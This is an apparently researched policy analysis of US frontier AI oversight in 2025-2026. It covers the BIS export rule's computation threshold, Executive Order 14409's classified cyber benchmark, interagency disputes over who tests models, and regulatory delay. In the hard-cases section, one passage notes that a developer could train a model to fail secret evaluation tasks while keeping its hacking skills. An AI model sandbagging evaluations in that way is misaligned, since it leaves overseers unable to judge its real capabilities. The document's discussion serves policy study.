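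BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce require licences for exports of sensitive technology. This gave BIS firmer legal ground than it had for the reporting proposal, since the Act is meant for restricting exports. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect on 13 January, before BIS had considered public comments. Companies had until 15 May to comment and to start complying with most of the rule.

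The rule again set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS considered computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country, and that BIS would presume it should refuse the licence. The control also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad using chips made with US technology.

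The exceptions were wide:

- Companies with headquarters in the US or certain allied countries could export weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
- Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt.
- Closed models were exempt if they took less computation to train than the largest open-weight model.
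- A company could build a closed model on top of an open one and stay exempt if its additional training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. This comes from WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

As the National Law Review points out, the exemption for weaker closed models allows the threshold to rise. If a developer publishes an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, every closed model below that figure can be exported without a licence, including a model at 2 × 10^26 that needed one the day before. The open model can come from any country, so a Chinese company could raise the American threshold.

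This exemption makes sense if the computation used to train a model is a good measure of how dangerous it is, because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. But a closed model could be much better at hacking than an open model that took more computation to train, and the rule would still exempt it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the threshold "largely symbolic". This view has some support, since BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to WilmerHale. But BIS also expected the most advanced models to reach the threshold soon, and the control could still matter a year after taking effect if closed models stay ahead of open ones.

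BIS had prepared the rule for about a year with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. It described no disagreements in its account of that work. The clearest conflict came afterwards, between BIS's positions under two successive presidents.

Companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it came out, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Federal Register lists 67 public comments. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concern the licences and the ranking of countries, not whether 10^26 operations was the right threshold for weights.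 Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS didn't specifically address what would happen to the weights control.

The rule has not been rescinded. BIS sent a final rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier said it planned to rescind "portions" of the January rule, which left it unclear whether the weights control would be removed.

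The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. Commerce told GAO that its press release had only started the rescission process. GAO agreed in its May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rescission was unfinished. But it found that Commerce's decision to stop enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce disagrees. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still found no formal rescission.

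A company that exports the weights of a model above the threshold without a licence may be breaking a rule that Commerce has promised not to enforce. As long as the text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, a later administration could start enforcing the rule without writing a new one.

### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention training computation and relies on the classified benchmark instead. The Federal Register text clearly lets the NSA director set the threshold, but it is less clear about who applies that threshold to a particular model. (Which agency should run the tests is a separate dispute.)

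The order's coverage is narrower than Biden's definition in one way, because it depends only on a model's cyber skills. A model that could help someone create a dangerous biological virus but was bad at hacking would not be covered.

The tasks in the test are secret, but cyber benchmarks generally ask a model to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or break into a simulated network, and count its successes. Even with a fixed set of tasks, the score depends on how officials run the test, including how many attempts they give the model at each task. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each task on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A rule that covers models that complete at least half the tasks would therefore exclude this model if it got one attempt at each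 and cover it if it got ten. Ten attempts is more realistic for attackers who can keep trying, but one may be more realistic where a failed attempt would alert the target.

The argument for measuring capability is that officials care about what a model can do, and computation is only indirect evidence of that. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. It also covers large models that are poor at hacking. But a computation threshold can cover a model months before anyone trains it. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have learned of training runs up to six months ahead, whereas testing a model's capability requires at least an early version of it.

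### Hard cases

One small model in the table has strong cyber skills but took only 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train, about 1/37 of the threshold. Its developer could have made it good at hacking by training it on a larger model's answers or by concentrating on computer code. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover this model, but also many harmless ones. Biden's order avoided that problem in biology by setting a lower threshold only for models trained on one kind of data. A similar threshold for models trained on code would work badly for cyber, because developers train most general models on code.

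Supporters of computation thresholds can reply that dangerous skills usually appear first in the largest models, so officials who watch those models would get some warning before small ones caught up. The warning would help officials prepare, but they would not learn from it who is building the small model or when it will come out.

A capability test handles this case better, but only if someone submits the model for testing. Under a voluntary framework, a small company may not want to, or may not realise that its model is dangerous. It could run public cyber tests first and approach the government if the results were high, but the order does not require this.

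Some models become more capable after their initial training. The 2024 proposal counted later stages, such as fine-tuning, as training. But its threshold applied to a "training run", and it left unclear whether separate runs should be added together. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on an initial run and 3 × 10^25 on a later run that teaches the model to hack. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the threshold, but neither run is over it alone. A company that fine-tuned someone else's large model would have an even stronger argument that its own run was too small to report.

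Developers can improve a model without more training by connecting it to hacking tools, giving it a way to keep notes during a long task, or letting it spend more time on each problem. A threshold based on training computation doesn't account for these improvements. Testers can measure their effect, but only for the tools they use in the test, so a model that scored below the benchmark threshold in June could exceed it in September with better tools. Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to maintain the benchmark but not to retest a model after release. Agencies could ask developers to return after a major upgrade, but they would need to define what counts as one.

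Biden's definition was meant to deal with this in advance by including models that someone could "easily" modify to become dangerous. That is a sensible description of the risk, but two engineers could well disagree about whether a particular model meets it.

If a rule uses a computation threshold, a company can work out whether the rule covers its next model before it buys the chips. The test under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a company may finish training without knowing whether the government will want the model before the company's partners get it. The company can ask officials during development, but it can't repeat the test to check their answer.

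There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. If they include unpatched flaws, publishing them would help attackers. Developers could also train on published tasks. A developer that wants to avoid coverage could train its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact, whereas with most benchmarks the worry is that developers will inflate their scores.

Those reasons apply less to the general form of the threshold, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it can use. The government could publish that information along with tasks it no longer uses. It could also show more to company employees with security clearances, though this would favour large companies that already have such staff. Agencies may already share their assessments with developers, so they could do some of this without a new order.

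Computation thresholds aren't always transparent either. To use the export rule's exemption for weaker closed models, a company had to compare its model's training computation with that of the largest open-weight model, whose developer may not have published the figure. According to the National Law Review, a company could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or it could ask BIS to decide. In difficult cases, the company would have to wait for an official answer, much as it does under the classified test.

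A rule could also combine the two approaches by requiring developers to submit models above a computation threshold for testing and basing any further restrictions on the results. Biden's reporting duty did this in part, since companies above the threshold had to send in their red-teaming results. A combined rule would let most developers know in advance whether their models need testing, and it would spare large but harmless models any further restrictions. It would still miss the small hacking model unless officials could also require testing of models below the threshold, and companies would then again have to guess which models the government might want to see.

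## Which agency leads

In 2026, several parts of the executive branch wanted to write the classified test in Executive Order 14409, run it on models and decide which scores matter. When several agencies share a task, the lead agency is the one that writes the draft or makes the final decision. The choice of lead can change how strict a rule is even if its wording stays the same.

If a developer hands over a model for 30 days, the choice of testing agency could affect what the developer and the public learn. CAISI might measure the model's hacking skills, send the developer the results and publish the scores. The NSA might run similar tasks, compare the model with methods it knows foreign hackers use, and classify most of what it finds. The developer then may not learn why officials are worried, and the public would not see the results.

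Agencies also look for different things. An intelligence agency will probably concentrate on foreign attackers, and the Treasury on banks. An agency without its own specialists has to rely on what the company tells it, and one that needs companies' voluntary cooperation has a reason not to annoy them.

### Shared powers

American agencies often share responsibility for the same problem. Fifteen of them have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work. The review also mentions President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water.

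*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) is the standard account of these arrangements in legal scholarship. ACUS adopted its term, "shared regulatory space", because calling such powers redundant would suggest that the agencies all do the same thing, when they often handle different parts of one problem. In AI testing, CAISI has the agreements with developers, the NSA knows what foreign hackers are doing, and CISA knows the weak points of critical infrastructure.

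Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions won't solve the problem. They recommend making agencies work together through requirements to consult one another, formal agreements and joint policymaking. Consultation is usually the weakest of these, since an agency can normally ignore the advice it has to ask for.

*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) distinguishes whether agencies' powers overlap from whether the agencies coordinate. CAISI and the NSA could run the same tests without comparing results, or do completely different jobs and share everything. So ending duplication wouldn't by itself get them to cooperate.

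Agencies also have reasons to claim authority early. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor excerpted in Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection*, expected "agency self-help measures" if courts deferred only to whichever agency was supreme in an area. Judges have since stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, but agencies have much the same incentive when a president is about to choose a lead, because an agency that already has staff and signed agreements is harder to pass over.

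This literature mostly concerns powers that Congress assigns to agencies. Congress hasn't divided the testing of frontier models among agencies, so the president does so by order and can change the division at any time. Officials who lose a dispute over who does the testing therefore have good reason to keep pressing their case.

### The proposal for an intelligence centre

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, ONCD, under National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, proposed a large centre for evaluating AI models. It would have sat within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, reported that the administration was "sharply split" over giving those agencies a bigger role. Its sources were two anonymous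 people familiar with the plan, which was not public. One person called the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that unnamed Commerce officials objected to intelligence agencies doing the testing. They thought companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see the tests as a weapon of American policy. It also describes a third camp of pro-industry aides, who could oppose both centres because they thought any regulation might slow American companies down.

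Commerce already had a working programme to defend. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI could now evaluate their models before and after release, and that developers could give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. These terms describe the depth of access more specifically than Executive Order 14409 does. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had first made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

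Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of its own, including clearance of new models. Commerce was in effect claiming work that the White House had not yet assigned, whether or not it meant to.

CAISI took the notice down on Friday 8 May, according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). When Rozen checked for Reuters the following Monday, the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's general website.

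Accounts differ on whether CAISI was told why it had to remove the page. The Next Web reports that CAISI staff were told to remove it but were given no explanation. In a later CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold cites sources who say the White House told CAISI that the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts could be true if the explanation reached CAISI's managers but not its staff. The agreements remained in place, and Gold still counts them among CAISI's advantages.

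### Bessent and Cairncross

The officials who wanted a stronger response to Mythos also disagreed among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model, and he played an unusually large role in drafting the order. That brought him into conflict with Cairncross, whose office was supposed to coordinate cybersecurity policy.

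Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over their "respective lanes" early in the process, citing three anonymous people, one of them a senior White House official. Four people, two of them officials, said Bessent was worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system.

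These accounts overlap, but they mostly describe Bessent's side. Cairncross may have had good reasons for taking longer, since a cyber director has to get many agencies to agree on a text, while a Treasury secretary worried about banks can push for speed without settling what the NSA or Commerce should do.

The Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order gave Bessent's Treasury two major roles and included Cairncross in almost every consultation.

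### Who leads what under the signed order

The order divides the main tasks as follows, in the text that the Federal Register printed.

| Task | Lead | Officials the lead must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies | CISA | OMB director, national security adviser, national cyber director |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
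| Classified benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), OSTP director, Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST) |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, OSTP director, CISA director, others in the Department of War |

Commerce has a say in designing the benchmark but doesn't appear in the last row, so the department with the most experience testing frontier models has no formal role in deciding which scores make a model "covered". The Treasury isn't in that row either, although it is one of the three agencies in charge of the benchmark. The NSA director must consult other officials but doesn't need their consent.

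The Next Web claims that the May draft would have given CAISI a "formal mandate", but the draft Gizmodo printed gives NIST only a consulting role. The Next Web may have been describing another version. Judging by the leaked text, though, CAISI had lost the lead before Trump cancelled the May signing.

ONCD didn't get its centre, since the order never mentions ODNI. The intelligence agencies still gained a lot through the NSA, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 adds to the NSA's role. The memorandum, which doesn't mention Commerce, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on protecting frontier technology. Horizon explains that this work could include joint red-teaming.

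The order makes the NSA, CISA and Treasury equal leads on the benchmark and the framework, and doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and that there was little public information about which Treasury offices would do the work. The NSA had one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber experts, and it will lead in practice if the other two depend on it for the technical work.

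The order's test covers only cyber skills, so the order puts no agency in charge of testing for biological or chemical risks. CAISI, however, already has a mandate to evaluate models for national security risks, including biological ones. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the military and the intelligence agencies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Energy's national laboratories already have classified facilities and specialists in all these fields, so a future order on biology might well have a different lead agency.

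### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman responded only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

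Executive Order 14409 doesn't require this pause. It classifies the new benchmarking process but doesn't mention CAISI or its existing reports. The officials gave the instruction informally, and no published document sets out its scope or when it ends.

Reports also disagree about how far CAISI had to withdraw. The Journal reported that CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Gold's sources say the White House told it to stop communicating with the public, which would keep its results from outsiders. They also say it was kept out of interagency meetings, which would deprive the agencies writing the benchmark of its advice.

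Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and didn't ask it to give up its role. He argued that public results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

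Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He evidently thought the White House was controlling what CAISI could publish. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But the text reads more naturally as giving the director only the threshold decision and leaving sharing to all three lead agencies.

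CAISI's publications since then include the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released on 23 July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

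Officials may have had two reasons to allow this report. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, so anyone could soon repeat the tests and secrecy would have achieved little. The results also put American models well ahead, which suits an administration that wants to show it is beating China. Neither reason would apply to a report on a dangerous new American model.

In October, CAISI issued voluntary guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Later that month, the company Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale developed the test with CAISI and tried it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On 24 November, NIST opened its draft guidance,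 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. By then, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI has resumed publishing in part. It issues guidance on how to test models and has helped evaluate a Chinese one, but none of these publications is a CAISI report on a new American model. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, says the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, but it is closer to the truth for reports on how safely the leading American systems behave, which people outside government wanted most.

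CAISI's position inside the government is also uncertain. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Critics fear that political officials will soften findings that embarrass companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. CAISI's previous director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

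### Intelligence-led or civilian-led testing

The best reason to put an intelligence agency in charge is that it has information other testers lack. The NSA may know which systems foreign spies are trying to enter and which unpatched flaws they use. A civilian team can show that a model breaks into a practice network, but may not know whether the model would help with the attacks that most worry the government. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. He wants CAISI to run those tests, but CAISI would need access to secrets that the intelligence agencies hold.

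Some findings are also dangerous to keep in an ordinary office. The Next Web reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. Anyone who stole a list of the unpatched ones could use it to attack computers worldwide. Intelligence agencies already have the secure buildings and cleared staff to guard such material.

But the NSA mostly knows about computers and communications. Uren points out that companies also worry about their models helping people make chemical or biological weapons, which isn't the agency's specialty. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones. When a model finds a security flaw, the agency may sometimes prefer to exploit it secretly rather than have it fixed.

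The need to protect dangerous findings doesn't justify keeping all of them secret. The Kimi K3 report gave the model's success rate without explaining how to carry out an attack. Officials could publish similar scores for American models after release while keeping the flaws themselves classified.

Supporters of civilian testing can point out that CAISI already has agreements with five leading developers and has staff who have tested their models. Much of the industry considers CAISI the natural point of contact, according to Gold, and some officials told her that no other agency had the right staff. They also thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Public results let other researchers find mistakes and customers compare models.

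CAISI is very small for the job, however. Gold puts its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding below $15 million. AP gives the budget as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Companies may prefer CAISI partly because it has no power to punish them. Their support is good evidence that they would cooperate with it, but weaker evidence that it would examine them strictly.

A civilian department can also be strict, though. In June, Commerce used export controls to restrict a frontier model, which Gold identifies as Anthropic's Mythos along with its public version, Fable. Those powers belong to a different part of the department from CAISI, but a company that gives CAISI a model may reasonably wonder what the rest of Commerce will do with the results.

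Commerce's claim that companies would avoid intelligence-led testing matters because the framework is voluntary. Suppose, hypothetically, that the NSA would catch 90% of the dangerous capabilities in the models it tests, but only half of all models reach it. If dangerous capabilities are spread evenly among models, the NSA would catch 45% of them. CAISI would catch more than that if every developer took part, even if its tests found only 60%. The NSA would catch more than CAISI if just over two-thirds of models reached it. If testing were compulsory, companies' preferences would matter much less.

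The evidence is mixed on whether companies would submit their models to an agency they distrust. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to distrust the NSA. Yet Anthropic worked closely with the White House while fighting the designation in court. A company that needs the government's goodwill may well submit its model to whichever agency the president chooses.

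Allies could be harder to persuade if the NSA leads. The Kimi K3 evaluation shows that a civilian American team can publish results with a foreign partner. American and British intelligence agencies cooperate closely, so Britain might accept an NSA-led system. Countries without such close ties have more reason to fear that an American spy agency would hold back results or use them against their companies.

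Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should help test models but shouldn't control the whole process. That seems the most sensible arrangement, and the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. CAISI could run the general tests and handle relations with developers, while the NSA supplied threat information and ran the tests that require classified information. Some people in the administration have suggested moving CAISI into another department or the White House. The agencies would still have to cooperate after such a move, because an intelligence centre would need outside biologists and a civilian one would need the NSA.

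Someone would still have to decide what CAISI may publish when the NSA objects. White House officials can now decide this privately, as they did in June. Congress could write CAISI's role and a right to publish into law, which would make it harder to stop CAISI from publishing. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can blur who is accountable and weaken the president's control over them. Weaker presidential control would be much of the appeal for people who want independent tests of American models.

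## What causes delay

The signing that President Trump called off on 21 May 2026 had already been delayed several times, according to Gold and Holmes. A draft order can be late because officials haven't finished writing it, an office won't approve it, or the president won't sign it. After he signs it, agencies can still be late with the work it requires. Different people are responsible for each kind of delay, so fixing one may not fix another.

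### Who can cause and end each delay

| Delay | Who can cause it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drafting | The officials writing the text, or superiors who haven't settled which of them leads | The lead official, or the president by choosing a lead or dropping a disputed part |
| Slow clearance | Any agency or White House office whose approval the draft needs | The OMB director or the president, who can overrule the objection |
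| Postponed signature | The president, sometimes at the urging of people who can reach him | The president |
| Missed implementation deadline | The agencies with the task, or a White House and Congress that gave them too little money or staff | The agencies, usually under pressure from the White House |

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether slow drafting or disagreement is delaying a rule. An agency that dislikes a draft can keep asking for changes, and reporters may hear only that the drafting is going slowly. A president can also avoid choosing between advisers who disagree by leaving a finished text unsigned.

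Outsiders can do little about a missed deadline in an executive order. When Congress sets a deadline by statute, people harmed by the delay can ask a court under the Administrative Procedure Act to make the agency act. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody a right to sue, so in practice only the president and his staff can enforce its deadlines.

### From Mythos to the signed order

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, and the administration's response ran as follows.

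| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos to the cancelled signing | 7 April to 21 May | 44 |
| Cancelled signing to the actual one | 21 May to 2 June | 12 |
| Announcement of Mythos to the signed order | 7 April to 2 June | 56 |
| Signed order to the deadline for the voluntary framework | 2 June to 1 August | 60 |
| Announcement of Mythos to that deadline | 7 April to 1 August | 116 |

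Drafting and clearance took up the first 44 days, but nobody outside the government can say how long each took, because the White House keeps no public log of when a draft order moves between offices. The friction between Bessent and Cairncross suggests that drafting was slow. But Bessent was the one complaining about the pace, and none of the reports explains why the earlier signing dates slipped.

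The 12-day delay after 21 May is easier to explain. Trump, who had heard from opponents of the draft shortly before, said he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried that it could be a "blocker" to the American lead over China. He postponed the signing, and the text went back to the drafters, who cut the access window and changed little else of substance. Axios reports that Trump, Sacks and White House staff were still discussing the order the day before he signed it, and industry sources believed that negotiations were still going on that morning.

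Those 12 days were about a fifth of the 56, and they probably made little difference. Had Trump signed on 21 May, the framework would have been due on 20 July instead of 1 August. By 20 July, the government had already restricted Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public. The 60 days the order gave agencies to design the framework mattered more than the missed signing.

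### The order's own deadlines

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks in Executive Order 14409 and their due dates. The last column adds what agencies are known to have done.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems | 2 July | Hard to verify, because the order names no document or result that agencies must produce |
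| Issue CISA directives, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help others to get them | 2 July | CISA issued one directive on 10 June, which covers part of the task |
| Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | 2 July | Hard to verify, because OMB doesn't have to publish its answer |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | 1 August | Hard to verify, because the order sets no number of hires |
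| Develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold | 1 August | Classified |
| Design the voluntary framework | 1 August | Finished on time, according to an unnamed White House official, but not published |

CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04 early, eight days after Trump signed the order. The directive tells civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Agencies rank each flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do once inside.

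CISA's notice doesn't mention the executive order. The directive also merges and updates two older ones, so CISA had very likely been working on it before June. Still, its acting director, Nick Andersen, presented binding directives as part of carrying out the order, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). An agency can meet a 30-day deadline much more easily with a nearly finished document than by starting from nothing, and IANS Research notes that CISA was short of capacity after funding cuts.

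The order put two related deadlines in the wrong sequence. By 2 July, CISA was supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and others get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the NSA had until 1 August to decide which models were covered. CISA could offer other tools in the meantime, but it couldn't know which models were covered until the NSA decided.

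K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch of the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, to 14 July, which was 12 days after its deadline. But the order only told the Treasury to "form" a clearinghouse, and officials said at the launch that it was already receiving reports of flaws and prioritising patches, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). The Treasury may therefore have formed it by the deadline and announced it afterwards.

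Even with a working intake system, fixing flaws can be slow. CyberScoop notes that after hackers exploited a flaw in the widely used Log4j software in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) adds that the order leaves open how the clearinghouse will share data and what legal protection companies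 get when they report their own flaws.

### The August framework

The claim that agencies finished the voluntary framework on time comes from an unnamed official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. An official also told CBS News on 3 August that it was final. The next day, the White House showed it to a group of AI companies. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and that it was unclear whether the text was final.

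Accounts also differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Semafor's sources said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. But *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, a personal newsletter, says Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July (Coleman, 2026). The companies may have seen a draft but not the final version. The order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", so it would be odd if the largest developers had seen nothing.

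The administration has released no text. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the briefing or heard about it, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and by 高:

- The framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk. Open-weight models are outside it for now.
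- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible rather than as an early version.
- Officials from several agencies do the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, with limits on access for employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees.

The benchmark, the threshold and the list of trusted partners remain secret. The public has only a rough, second-hand account of how a review works, and doesn't know which models go through it or who gets them early. Semafor points out that companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read.

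Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, the agencies met their deadline by leaving the hardest question for later. The NSA's secret threshold may fill this gap, but most developers have no way to check. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a Defense Department steering committee ordered by Congress could likewise deliver something that satisfies the law but puts off the harder disagreements.

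The request for launch-ready models also weakens Sacks's argument that the 30-day review could run alongside a developer's own pre-release work, because a developer that waits until its model is nearly ready has less of that work left. If it has five days of preparation left and the government takes all 30, the review adds 25 days to the release. Sacks was so concerned about timing that he asked whether the 30 days were calendar or business days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). They are calendar days; 30 business days would be six weeks.

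Sacks said the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to minor updates. That would make such delays rarer but not shorter, and it again depends on a definition that companies haven't seen.

### What research on regulations has found

Federal regulations usually take much longer than executive orders. In 2009, GAO published case studies of 16 finished rules from several agencies. They took about four years on average, but that figure is at best a rough guide because the sample was small and the times ranged from one year to nearly 14. Officials blamed delays on the complexity of the subject, managers moving staff to other priorities, and the amount of review inside and outside the agency.

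Curtis Copeland, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, measured only OIRA's part of the process in a 2013 study for ACUS. OIRA's reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior staff at 11 departments and agencies told Copeland that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. They also cited more consultation between offices and a smaller OIRA staff as reasons for the delay.

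The 2013 figure probably overstates how slow OIRA had become by then. OIRA counts each review in the year it ends, so the long waits of old rules that officials cleared after the election raised the 2013 average. The interviews are better evidence that politics lengthened the reviews. A rule can stay at OIRA for months even when nobody there is analysing it.

Many legal scholars argue that hearings, analyses, White House reviews and lawsuits have "ossified" rulemaking, so that agencies take years over a rule or give up. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea statistically. In a 2010 article, they compared federal rules that faced different procedural requirements and found that the requirements mostly didn't stop agencies from acting or from acting in reasonable time. In a 2012 article on the Interior Department's rules between 1950 and 1990, they again found little sign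 of serious ossification.

These results are a useful corrective, but they apply less to a rule on frontier models. Most federal rules are routine, whereas this one would be new, technical and contested, like the slow ones in GAO's sample. The results also leave out any rules that agencies never started because the procedure looked too burdensome.

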